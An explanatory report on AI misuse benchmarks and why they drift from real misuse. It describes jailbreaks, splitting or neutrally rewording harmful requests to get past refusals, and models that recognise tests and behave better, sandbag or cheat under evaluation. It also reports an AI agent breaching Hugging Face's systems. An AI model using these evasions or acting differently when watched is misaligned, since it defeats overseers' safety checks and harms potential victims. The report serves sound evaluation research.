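# Keeping AI misuse benchmarks current and acting on their results

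## What does a misuse benchmark measure, and what does it leave out?

A misuse benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule used to test how much an AI system could help someone cause harm. The tasks come from fields such as hacking, biology or fraud. Some benchmarks keep the same tasks for years, while others get new ones on a schedule. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have run them too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, companies and governments base "highly consequential decisions" about releasing models partly on evaluations like these.

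A misuse benchmark produces a score, such as the share of tasks a model solved or the share of harmful requests it refused. The people deciding whether to release the model want to know whether anyone will get hurt. Inferring that from the score takes several steps of reasoning, any of which can fail.

### What engineers mean by risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk is a hazard together with an estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition of *Risk* has the same three parts: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) applies these definitions to language models. Its example of a hazard is a model whose output is biased against some groups of people. The hazard becomes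 a risk only when it is given a severity, here "critical" (several people might suffer physical or mental injury), and a likelihood, here between one in a thousand and one in ten.

Misuse requires somebody to decide to do harm, so its likelihood has two parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) separates how often people start a given kind of attack from the chance that they complete it.

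A benchmark covers the hazard and some of the likelihood. If a model can break into a practice server, a hazard exists. If it refuses 95% of harmful requests, that helps to estimate how often an attacker would get what he asked for. But nothing in the test bears on how many people will ask. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, show how much this matters with figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model from Anthropic. The model failed to refuse about 5% of hateful requests and 19% of violent or extremist ones, a fourfold gap. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, violent or extremist requests were also between five and six times as common as hateful ones. Multiply the two and the gap in how often users would actually get such material is more like twenty-two-fold. (The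 paper prints a still larger gap, which its own inputs do not yield.)

The benchmarks hardly measure consequences. Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% use a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only measure. Just 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they chose. Some benchmark builders acknowledge this. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which describes a standard safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, says that the test's list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, combines refusals and severity into one figure, but warns that the unit is rubric points per query and not a calibrated probability of real-world harm.

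### Four kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best, with its safeguards off or set aside. For example, an evaluator testing hacking ability might hide a short string of text in a file on a practice server, protect the file with a weak password, and give the model a command line. The model scores a point if it prints the string. This exercise is a proxy task, a safe or simplified stand-in for the harmful one. The model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and further training to get its best performance.

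A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and access limits stop harmful use. AILuminate's official test has 12,000 prompts spread evenly over twelve categories of hazard. One of the milder categories covers specialised advice. If a user asks how to vote by post in the next election, an answer that only gives the instructions fails. The same answer passes if it adds that the information may be unreliable and that the user should check with a qualified person. Graders must ignore whether the advice is true, so a wrong answer can pass if it includes the disclaimer.

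Capability and safeguard evaluations are easy to confuse, but a high score is bad news on the first and good news on the second. If a model refuses a hacking exercise, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have completed it. A good refusal rate, in turn, is only weak evidence of how the model would hold up against determined attackers. AILuminate, for example, includes only simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards), such as a user claiming to be a safety researcher, and each attempt is a single exchange. Red-teaming goes further by having people or programs play the attacker and adapt to the model's responses, but the results depend heavily on who is on the team and how many rounds they get.

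An uplift study tests people to measure uplift, which is how much more they can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they already have. What they can achieve without the system is the baseline. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off.

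Records of actual misuse are another source of evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, with records up to the end of August 2026. Fraud, fabricated information and cyberattacks appear often in those records. For catastrophic risks, the report finds little real-world exposure and relies mainly on capability tests and expert judgement, so the evidence is thinnest for the most serious harms.

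Benchmarks get so much of the attention mostly because anyone can run one on every new model at relatively low cost. Murray and colleagues rate red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive evidence, but both take a lot of money and effort, apply to one model at a time and go out of date quickly. Incident reports are scarce and concern older models.

### From an item to a decision

Developers who use a misuse benchmark to decide whether to release a model reason from test items to a score, then to capability, uplift, risk and finally the decision, and they make assumptions at each step.

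1. Item to score. The assumption is that the scoring rule records what happened. With a string on a server this is easy. With free text, another AI model often does the marking, and Yu and colleagues note that scores frequently move with the random seed, the phrasing of the prompt or the version of the marker.
2. Score to capability. Here the assumption is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Yu and colleagues describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy": builders turn an abstract idea into a few scenarios, then boil the scenarios down to a number, and something gets lost both times. A low score may mean poor elicitation, or a model that recognised the test and behaved differently. A high one may mean that the items were in the training data. At saturation, when models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart or rules anything out, the score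 carries little information. And there is benchmark drift, the growing mismatch between what a test measures and the misuse that it should represent.
3. Capability to uplift. This assumes that a person can get the ability out of the model and did not have it already. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Yet the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. The tasks differ, so the results do not contradict each other, but someone who had seen only the computer-based result would probably have guessed wrong about the laboratory.
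4. Uplift to risk. Somebody has to want to do the harm, manage all the remaining steps and get past the defences. A threat model spells this out: who would attack, by what steps, with what resources and to what end. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that in biology the uplift in information is large and the tests of it have run out of room, while uplift over the whole path to a weapon is low and uncertain.
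5. Risk to decision. The assumption is that someone has settled how much risk is acceptable. Developers mostly do this in a frontier AI framework, a published policy on which severe risks they test for and what they do with the results. The usual device is a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer promises further safeguards or a halt.

Capability thresholds base the decision on what a model can do without assessing uplift or risk, which Murray and colleagues object to. Some frameworks mention uplift, but that doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one that sets its threshold at "material uplift" without defining "material". A more demanding option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a given use. Its writers must at least state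 how they get from capability to uplift to risk, so that others can challenge each step.

The meaning of a misuse result depends heavily on the baseline. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a method around marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what society already faces from web search, older software or other models. They wrote about models that anyone can download, but the method applies more widely. The analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that the model adds risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

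One of their worked cases was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. In February 2024, the marginal risk looked low because attackers had used fuzzers (programs that feed software malformed input until it breaks) for years and defenders could run the same tools. By 2026, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described AI that finds and exploits vulnerabilities at a speed and scale beyond teams of human experts. The 2024 assessment of low risk has held up less well than the method used to reach it.

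The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some companies state their tolerance for risk as marginal risk over existing models. Developers can also abuse this standard. If every developer compares its new model with a rival's latest model, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps rising.

### The same model in different hands

Researchers call misuse risk socio-technical because it depends on the model, the people who use it and the defences around it. CSIS describes this risk in terms of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials and access the actor has for reaching that point, and AI adds rungs to it. An explanation of uranium enrichment does very little for a person with no centrifuges, but rather more for a state that has an industrial base and a few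 gaps in its knowledge.

Access rules also matter, because a developer who keeps a model behind an online service can watch for abuse and close accounts. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer can do neither once people have downloaded the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Defences can also make a new ability nearly useless. For example, an email filter will catch many fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

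Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, put this idea in the form that later work on AI testing adopted. Borrowing from system safety engineering, they proposed three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers the system and its parts, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. In their example of misinformation, testers can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether readers believe those statements depends on who the readers are and whether the application labels synthetic content. Whether public trust in the media suffers depends on things like the presence of good fact-checkers.

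Weidinger and colleagues divide safety evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Benchmarks belong to the capability layer, while uplift studies extend into human interaction and records of misuse give some evidence of systemic impact. Weidinger and colleagues called capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient", and found few evaluations of the other two layers among those available in October 2023. The 2026 review gives little sign that this has changed, since 68% of the benchmarks it covers rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges with a model.

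### Start from harms or from tests?

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University goes further and argues that assessment should begin with harms to actual people and work back to the hazards that contribute to them. It objects that current practice starts with a hypothetical hazard in the model and traces a path from it to harm, after which nearly all the remedies target the model too. Reducing hazards one at a time in this way may not reduce harm overall. The essay compares this approach to the rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina, when the emphasis on the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

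Khlaaf reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. She argues that a risk assessment needs a defined operating context, which general-purpose models lack. They have so many possible uses that their risk is "intractable" to evaluate. She proposes specifying the conditions of use first.

The case for standard tests is more practical. They take few resources to run, other people can repeat them, and they allow comparison between models. The US standards agency NIST recommends them in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), especially where time, expertise or resources are short, but accepts that they cannot meet every objective. Weidinger and colleagues insisted on context but also wanted standardisation, because the evaluations of 2023 were so ad hoc that they were hard to compare or reproduce.

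The Knight essay's approach is hard to apply to harms that haven't happened yet. Its case study is sexual abuse through AI-made images, where there are already many cases to start from. There are none for an engineered pandemic, so a developer has to make decisions before one happens, based on a harm that someone has imagined in detail.

Benchmarks can still be chosen by starting from the harm. Murray and colleagues start with an attacker, a target and a method, lay out the steps of the attack and estimate the risk without AI. They pick benchmarks only at the fourth of six stages, each for a particular part of the scenario. The process is laborious, since their lists for cyberattacks alone gave 560 combinations, which they had to prune. It also shows how few existing tests fit. For the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the team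 rejected most of the available indicators, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or were graded by an AI model. In the initial results, the team had to use two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, for every factor.

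## Why do misuse benchmarks fall behind real misuse?

Benchmarks rarely change after publication, while models, attackers and defences keep changing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies critical of benchmarks and lists "one-time testing logic" among the recurring faults. The resulting benchmark drift has at least seven causes. Some make a model look safer than it is and others make it look more dangerous, so adding a fixed margin can't correct an old score. The direction of the error also depends on whether the test measures capability or safeguards.

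### Saturation

Suppose a hacking test has 50 tasks. This year's model solves 20, next year's solves 45, and the one after that solves 49. The third model may be far more capable than the second even though it solved only four more tasks, because only five were left to solve.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that tests intended to stay hard for years now saturate in months. In one year, leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to favour human experts over AI. On OSWorld, which consists of tasks on an ordinary computer, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66% during 2025.

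*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation across 60 benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and coding. For each benchmark, it divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio, R, and calculated a saturation index, exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its uncertainty. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation.

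The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on one choice in the method. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n items as if it had only √n. A 400-item test on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92% gets a saturation index of 0.86, but it would get 0.05 if all 400 items counted. The order of the benchmarks, from most to least saturated, hardly changes between the two methods. However, only 18% stay in the same saturation band, so the finding is much less firm than it sounds.

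Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. A misuse benchmark may therefore need replacing soon after it comes out.

A saturated capability test understates how much more dangerous the newest model is than the last one. People can also overestimate a model by treating full marks on easy proxy tasks as proof that it can do the real task. Safeguard tests saturate too, and high scores on them can overstate how safe a system is under attack. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a standard collection of safety tests. Yet when testers added jailbreaks to the AILuminate prompts, nearly every system's score dropped, in some cases by a full grade or more on a five-grade scale.

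Evaluators can easily detect saturation by checking whether the leading models' scores still differ by more than the noise, and whether models with similar scores on the benchmark score differently on a harder one.

### The lost upper limit

Saturation matters most for release decisions, because developers have used low scores as an argument for safety. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, describes the reasoning that a model that can't pass a biology quiz presumably can't help anyone build a bioweapon. The real task is harder than the quiz, so failing the quiz is good evidence that the model would fail at the real task, provided that the testers got the model's best performance. Passing is only weak evidence that the model could do the real task, so once models pass, the quiz no longer sets an upper limit on their ability,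 only a lower one.

The article's example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to resist web searches. Models reached human level on it within a year of its release in 2023. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on containing untrustworthy AI, predicted that "inability arguments", which hold that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious harm, "will fail over the next year". This has mostly happened in biology, where *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* described tests on which models had little room left to improve their scores.

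Harder tests take more expert time to prepare, which makes it difficult to keep up with new models. If a benchmark has 40 tasks that each take an expert a week, and three experts attempt each one to establish a human baseline, that comes to 120 working weeks before anyone has tested a model. By then a new model may be able to do most of the tasks. Developers can also stop arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability and argue instead that their safeguards will prevent people from misusing it. That argument may be sound, but it needs different evidence. When the *Transformer* article appeared, Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR thought the field was "not at all" ready to provide it.

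### Leaked items and better tools

Benchmark builders publish their items so that others can repeat the test. Copies spread across the web, which developers collect as training data, so the next model may have seen the answers. Some developers may also deliberately train on similar material. In 2025, critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of its Llama 4 model for a public ranking, and of possibly training it on test data, which the company disputed.

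If a capability test's items leak into the training data, the test can overstate risk, because the model may remember solutions it could not have found itself. Leaks are more dangerous in safeguard tests because they can make a model look safer than it is. A model that has learned to refuse a few hundred well-known prompts may have a high refusal rate but still answer the same requests when they are reworded. To detect either problem, evaluators can write new items of the same difficulty and see whether the score changes. If they have access to the training data, they can also search it for the test items.

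Keeping benchmark items secret helps prevent memorisation, but models can still improve until the benchmark no longer tells the top ones apart. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private, so this is not strong evidence against secrecy.

Improvements in elicitation make old capability scores too low. A model can score higher a year after its release, without any change to the model, because somebody has written a better program around it that lets it run commands, check the results and try again. Attackers can use that program too, but the published score still reflects what the original testers got out of the model, so it understates the current risk.

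Even small choices of wording can affect a benchmark's results. While studying whether models can tell a test from real use, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on others. A tester who reused the same wording would have concluded that those other models lacked the ability.

The remedy is to rerun old models with current tools. If last year's model now scores 60% instead of 40%, the difference is due to elicitation, and results for other models from that time are probably also too low. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because their developers can't withdraw them and anyone can train them further.

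### Rival tools, safeguards and attackers

An uplift figure can also go out of date because the baseline has changed. Early measurements usually used web search as the baseline, but an attacker today can download a capable AI model and run it privately. Stanford HAI tracks the gap between the best closed model and the best downloadable one on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. The gap was 15.2% in May 2023, fell to 0.5% by August 2024 and was back up to about 3% by March 2026. These votes measure which answers people prefer, so the gap in dangerous abilities may have changed differently.

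If a free model already gives most of the help, uplift measured against web search overstates how much harm a company would prevent by withholding its own model. But the danger may still be large even if the uplift over the free model is small, because everyone may already have access to the help. Researchers can address this by giving one comparison group only the internet and another the best tools anyone can get that month, then publishing both results.

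Safeguards can change even faster. In July 2025, xAI relaxed the safety filters on its chatbot Grok in an update. Users soon got it to produce antisemitic abuse and praise for Hitler, and the company removed the content and temporarily switched off Grok's text replies. Any refusal rate measured before that update would have made the new version look too safe. When a company tightens its filters, the old score overstates the risk instead. This kind of drift is the easiest to catch, since anyone with access can send the same few hundred prompts to the live service every week. Outsiders can't just test after each update, because companies don't always announce them.

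Attackers also switch methods when one stops working, so a test of the old method overstates the risk from that method and misses the new one. Some tests never matched attackers' methods. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that safety tests tend to use openly harmful requests, whereas people often split difficult misuse into requests that each look harmless. To find these gaps, evaluators have to compare tests with records of real misuse.

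### What people do with AI

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Until 2022, it recorded fewer than 100 a year. These totals include accidents and malfunctions as well as deliberate misuse.

In March 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about fraudsters impersonating him with AI-generated videos and fake accounts. Many of the victims were older women who believed they were in a private relationship with him. One nearly divorced her husband and planned to travel across the country to meet the man she thought was Jin.

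The other case followed the bankruptcy of Joann Fabrics, an American craft retailer. Scammers put up copies of its website that offered steep discounts, then took shoppers' money and card details. Security experts said AI tools now let criminals clone a real site in minutes, translate it and publish dozens of variations without writing any code.

A typical misuse benchmark would have given little warning of either fraud. Copying a shop's page layout or translating a product list into Polish is ordinary commercial work, and a model that refused to do it would frustrate legitimate users. The fraudsters in the Joann case needed AI to do work that a competent web designer could do, but cheaply and many times over. A capability test normally records only whether a model can complete a task, which leaves out most of what made AI useful to them. The fraud against Jin Dong's fans relied on video,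 on accounts at social media companies and on the victims' trust, none of which a test of a chatbot's written answers covers.

The same mismatch affects sexual imagery. AILuminate has a category for child exploitation, but it grades text, while the abuse in the Knight Institute's case study was committed with images. Developers also publish few results on existing standard tests. Stanford HAI checked for results from seven leading models on nine benchmarks of safety and related qualities. Most of the results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks. The nine included HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which test responses to harmful requests, and MakeMePay, which tests whether a model can talk someone into handing over money. The companies also run their own tests, but outsiders can't easily compare them.

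People who build capability tests focus far more on hacking and biological weapons than on fake shops. This is reasonable because the worst cases are so much worse, but it makes a model's results on those tests a poor guide to the harm it is most likely to cause next month.

The incident records have serious biases. Human editors check each entry in the AI Incident Database, which makes it reliable but slow, and its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor collects news reports automatically in many languages. It averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026. That rate equals about 3,900 a year, roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. Because the two counts differ so much, neither can be read as the true amount of harm.

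Both databases depend on somebody noticing and publicising an incident. Victims of romance fraud or fake sexual images may be too ashamed to come forward, and many people who lose money to a cloned website never learn that AI was involved. A successful influence operation is even less likely to appear, because it works best when nobody recognises it as one. The reports that AI companies publish about banned accounts cover only the misuse that each company detected on its own service, so they miss anyone who runs a downloaded model at home. The databases are also somewhat biased towards overcounting, because journalists currently find a fraud more interesting if it involves AI, and part of the rise in incidents probably reflects that interest.

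For these reasons, the records are much better at showing that a type of misuse exists than at showing how common it is. If cloned shops keep appearing in the records and no benchmark covers them, the benchmarks have a gap. But the absence of a type of misuse from the records is weak evidence that nobody is doing it.

### When models recognise the test

The remaining cause of drift is that models can often detect when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked about the source of each. They then measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and in all three families of closed models the newest did best. The real-use transcripts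 came from public collections, which may differ from the traffic that companies see.

This shows that models can tell the difference when asked. It is harder to establish whether they think about it unprompted and behave differently as a result. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, as it responded to 55 misuse requests from the FORTRESS collection, each run 500 times. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it suspected a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned that the user might be testing its safety.

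Part of the gap comes from the mix of requests, since some prompt more suspicion than others. If every request counts equally, the refusal rates still differ widely, at 38.8% and 73.6%. But these are correlations, and a blatantly harmful request might cause both the suspicion and the refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri also deliberately chose the requests that had produced the most talk of testing. This model seems to react more strongly than most other open models, so refusal rates in general may not be inflated by this much.

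In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether a model's remarks about being tested cause it to refuse more often. They found the artificial neurons whose activity rose or fell most when the model wrote about being tested, and held them at their average level for the rest of its reasoning. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and also refused less often. But refusals fell even in runs where it would not have mentioned a test, and the remarks themselves explained little of the change. Some of the same neurons seem to contribute directly to refusal. Counting how often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor way to estimate the error in its score.

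If a model behaves better under test, a safeguard evaluation understates the risk. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety scores can become "optimistic upper bounds". An evaluation can also overstate the risk, as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes, because a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real appears to be at stake. On capability tests, a model might deliberately underperform and so look less dangerous, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat and so look more capable than it is.

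Testers can sometimes tell that a model has recognised a test by reading its reasoning. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. The same article reports that Anthropic's later Mythos model behaved as if it had recognised a test without leaving any trace of this in its reasoning. Testers therefore need other checks, such as measuring how recognisable each benchmark is and comparing a model's behaviour on the test with its behaviour on similar real requests. Even then, they may sometimes learn little from a result. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic report on a Claude model in which the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without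 substantial further experiments.

### Is a saturated test still useful?

Defenders of old benchmarks can reply that a test doesn't need to rank the best models to be worth running. It could serve as a minimum check that any model should pass before release, or as a warning that a model has reached a worrying level of ability.

A minimum check is worth running. If a new model answers a third of openly harmful requests, its developer has learned something important with very little effort, even if every rival passed the same test two years ago. Such checks can also catch an update that weakens the filters. But presenting a pass as evidence of safety is misleading, because nearly everyone passes and the jailbreak results show that passing guarantees little.

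A saturated test is less useful as a warning. A developer can learn from it that models have gained an ability, but once the company's leading models have all triggered the warning, the test can't show whether the next model is more dangerous. Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is harmless when a valid test shows that models have truly mastered the task. For a misuse benchmark, this requires proxy tasks that are close to the real harm, and many are not. A sensible rule would be to treat full marks as a reason to run slower and more expensive tests, and to assume in the meantime that the model has the ability.

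Old tests may be most useful on weaker models. A benchmark that the leading systems saturated in 2025 can still distinguish between small models that run on a laptop, so it can show when a dangerous ability becomes available to people whom no company can monitor or cut off. Researchers also need this information to keep the baseline for uplift up to date.

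## What do hacking tests say about real attacks?

Hacking is a good field for checking test scores against actual harm, because police and security firms have counted attacks for decades. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at Cisco, objected in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that many papers on hacking benchmarks present a completed task as direct evidence of risk. They wanted analysts to also ask whether attackers would bother to use the ability and how much damage they would do with it.

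Lukošiūtė and Swanda had adversarial examples in mind as a precedent. These are inputs, such as images, that someone has altered by calculation so that an AI system misreads them. Researchers have studied them since 2013, and an early landmark paper has more than 18,000 citations. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which criminals had used them to do harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

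### Why attackers adopt a tool

Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four factors that affect whether attackers adopt an AI tool. The tool may cut the cost of an operation, which matters most to criminals who are after money. It may let them attack many victims at once, which also appeals to spies and propagandists. Ease of use matters most to opportunists with little experience. Attackers are also more likely to adopt a tool that evades existing defences at least as well as their current methods.

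The resulting harm also depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new type of attack possible, and whether it lets people who previously lacked the skill carry out attacks.

The framework is a checklist with no weights or rule for combining the answers, so two analysts could agree on every factor and still disagree about the total risk. But using it requires them to say which factor they think has changed.

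### A hundred ordinary questions

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried out the framework on a kind of misuse that AI companies had already documented, in which attackers ask a chatbot for help with small technical jobs. Existing tests covered this badly because some measured whether a model could hack on its own, and others used blunt requests that real attackers were unlikely to type, such as how to make money from ransomware.

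The test has 100 questions based on ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Each question has one version that states the malicious purpose and a neutral one that adds the sort of detail a working programmer would give. For example, a request for help with a method of smuggling files becomes a complaint that a script has a bug and isn't saving its output. A program marked the answers by checking for expected text or by running the model's code in an isolated container.

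The questions cover nine of the twelve attack stages in the paper's table. They include nothing on acquiring infrastructure, getting into a network or moving between machines once inside. In the stages they do cover, there are only 5 to 16% as many questions as catalogued techniques. The gaps exist partly because some steps depend on the particular target, which makes them hard to ask about in general terms and to mark automatically.

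They tested three models, five times each. The first four columns of figures give the share of requests that the model did not refuse.

| Model | HarmBench (blunt requests) | CyberSecEval 2 | Purpose stated | Neutral wording | Correct answers to neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

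The wording made far more difference than the choice of model. Someone who saw only the HarmBench column would think that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly all help with hacking. System administrators ask many of the same questions, so the high figures for neutral wording don't mean that the safeguards failed nine times in ten. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusals can't prevent this kind of misuse, because a model that refused these requests would turn away too many legitimate users.

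They still judged the risk to be moderate. A chatbot that was right about half the time made attackers somewhat faster and helped them learn, but it did not cut costs much or let them attack many more victims. It did not seem to affect how well they evaded defences. Capable state-backed groups might use it, but mainly to speed up techniques they already knew, and complete novices still couldn't carry out an attack from start to finish.

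The authors also said they would worry more if, for example, a freely downloadable model without safety training scored much higher on their questions, tools automated the later stages of a ransomware attack, or AI agents no longer needed an expert to set them up.

### Was writing the bottleneck in phishing?

Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or money by posing as somebody they trust. AI-written phishing emails appear to meet all four conditions for adoption, since they are cheap, easy to produce in bulk and more fluent than many human ones. If the difficulty of writing emails had been limiting phishing, attacks should have surged after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

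Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop. It attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, which gave away web addresses. If losing free addresses cut attacks that sharply, the supply of addresses probably limited phishers more than the quality of their writing did.

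Fluency may even be the wrong thing to test. The researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, because anyone who still replies is likely to be an easy victim. His argument makes sense for bulk scams, but much less for an email aimed at one company's accountant.

Later figures mostly support the argument through 2025. Complaints to the FBI about phishing and similar impersonation fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to about 193,000 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025, according to *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026). APWG (2026) counted 3.76 million phishing attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025.

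Phishing counts have started to climb in 2026. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) gives 1,069,681 attacks for the second quarter, 10% more than in the first but still fewer than in the second quarter of 2025. Its count for June was the highest for any month since April 2023. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* shows a 43% rise in reports from the three months ending in April to the three months ending in July, and Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a sharp rise in phishing emails at the end of September. Slow adoption of AI, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda had allowed for, could explain these increases, but so could other factors. APWG's report attributes much of a recent jump in fraudulent requests for wire transfers to a single gang.

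These counts are also a poor way to detect whether better writing helps attackers. APWG's main figure is the number of phishing websites, which wouldn't change if AI made every email twice as convincing.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of those losses came from investment scams and that the FBI thinks the AI totals may be too low. In a typical investment scam, fraudsters win a victim's trust through long conversations, and criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to do this work. Labour could well be what limits these scams, and a chatbot could replace a lot of it.

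Hacking benchmarks don't test for any of this. The five crimes that the FBI groups as cyber threats (ransomware, data breaches, malware, botnets and the hijacking of phone numbers) made up only about 2.5% of reported losses in 2025. The true share is higher, because the ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims don't report a loss. Even so, most of the money criminals took online in 2025 did not depend on the skills these benchmarks measure.

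### AI in real intrusions

The evidence on break-ins has changed more than the evidence on phishing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had uncovered a nation state's espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, mentions the case in *A Frontier Fortnight*. The blogger foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025, whereas the 2026 edition described real cases of state-backed groups using AI for partly autonomous attacks. These cases bear on the type of attacker, one of the items on Lukošiūtė and Swanda's list, because they show that the most capable attackers have adopted AI agents, at least sometimes.

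In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an intruder had reached some of its internal data and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called the intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first documented attacks of its kind. OpenAI then disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing. So the incident is strong evidence that AI agents can break into a real company's live systems, but it is no evidence that criminals have started using them for this.

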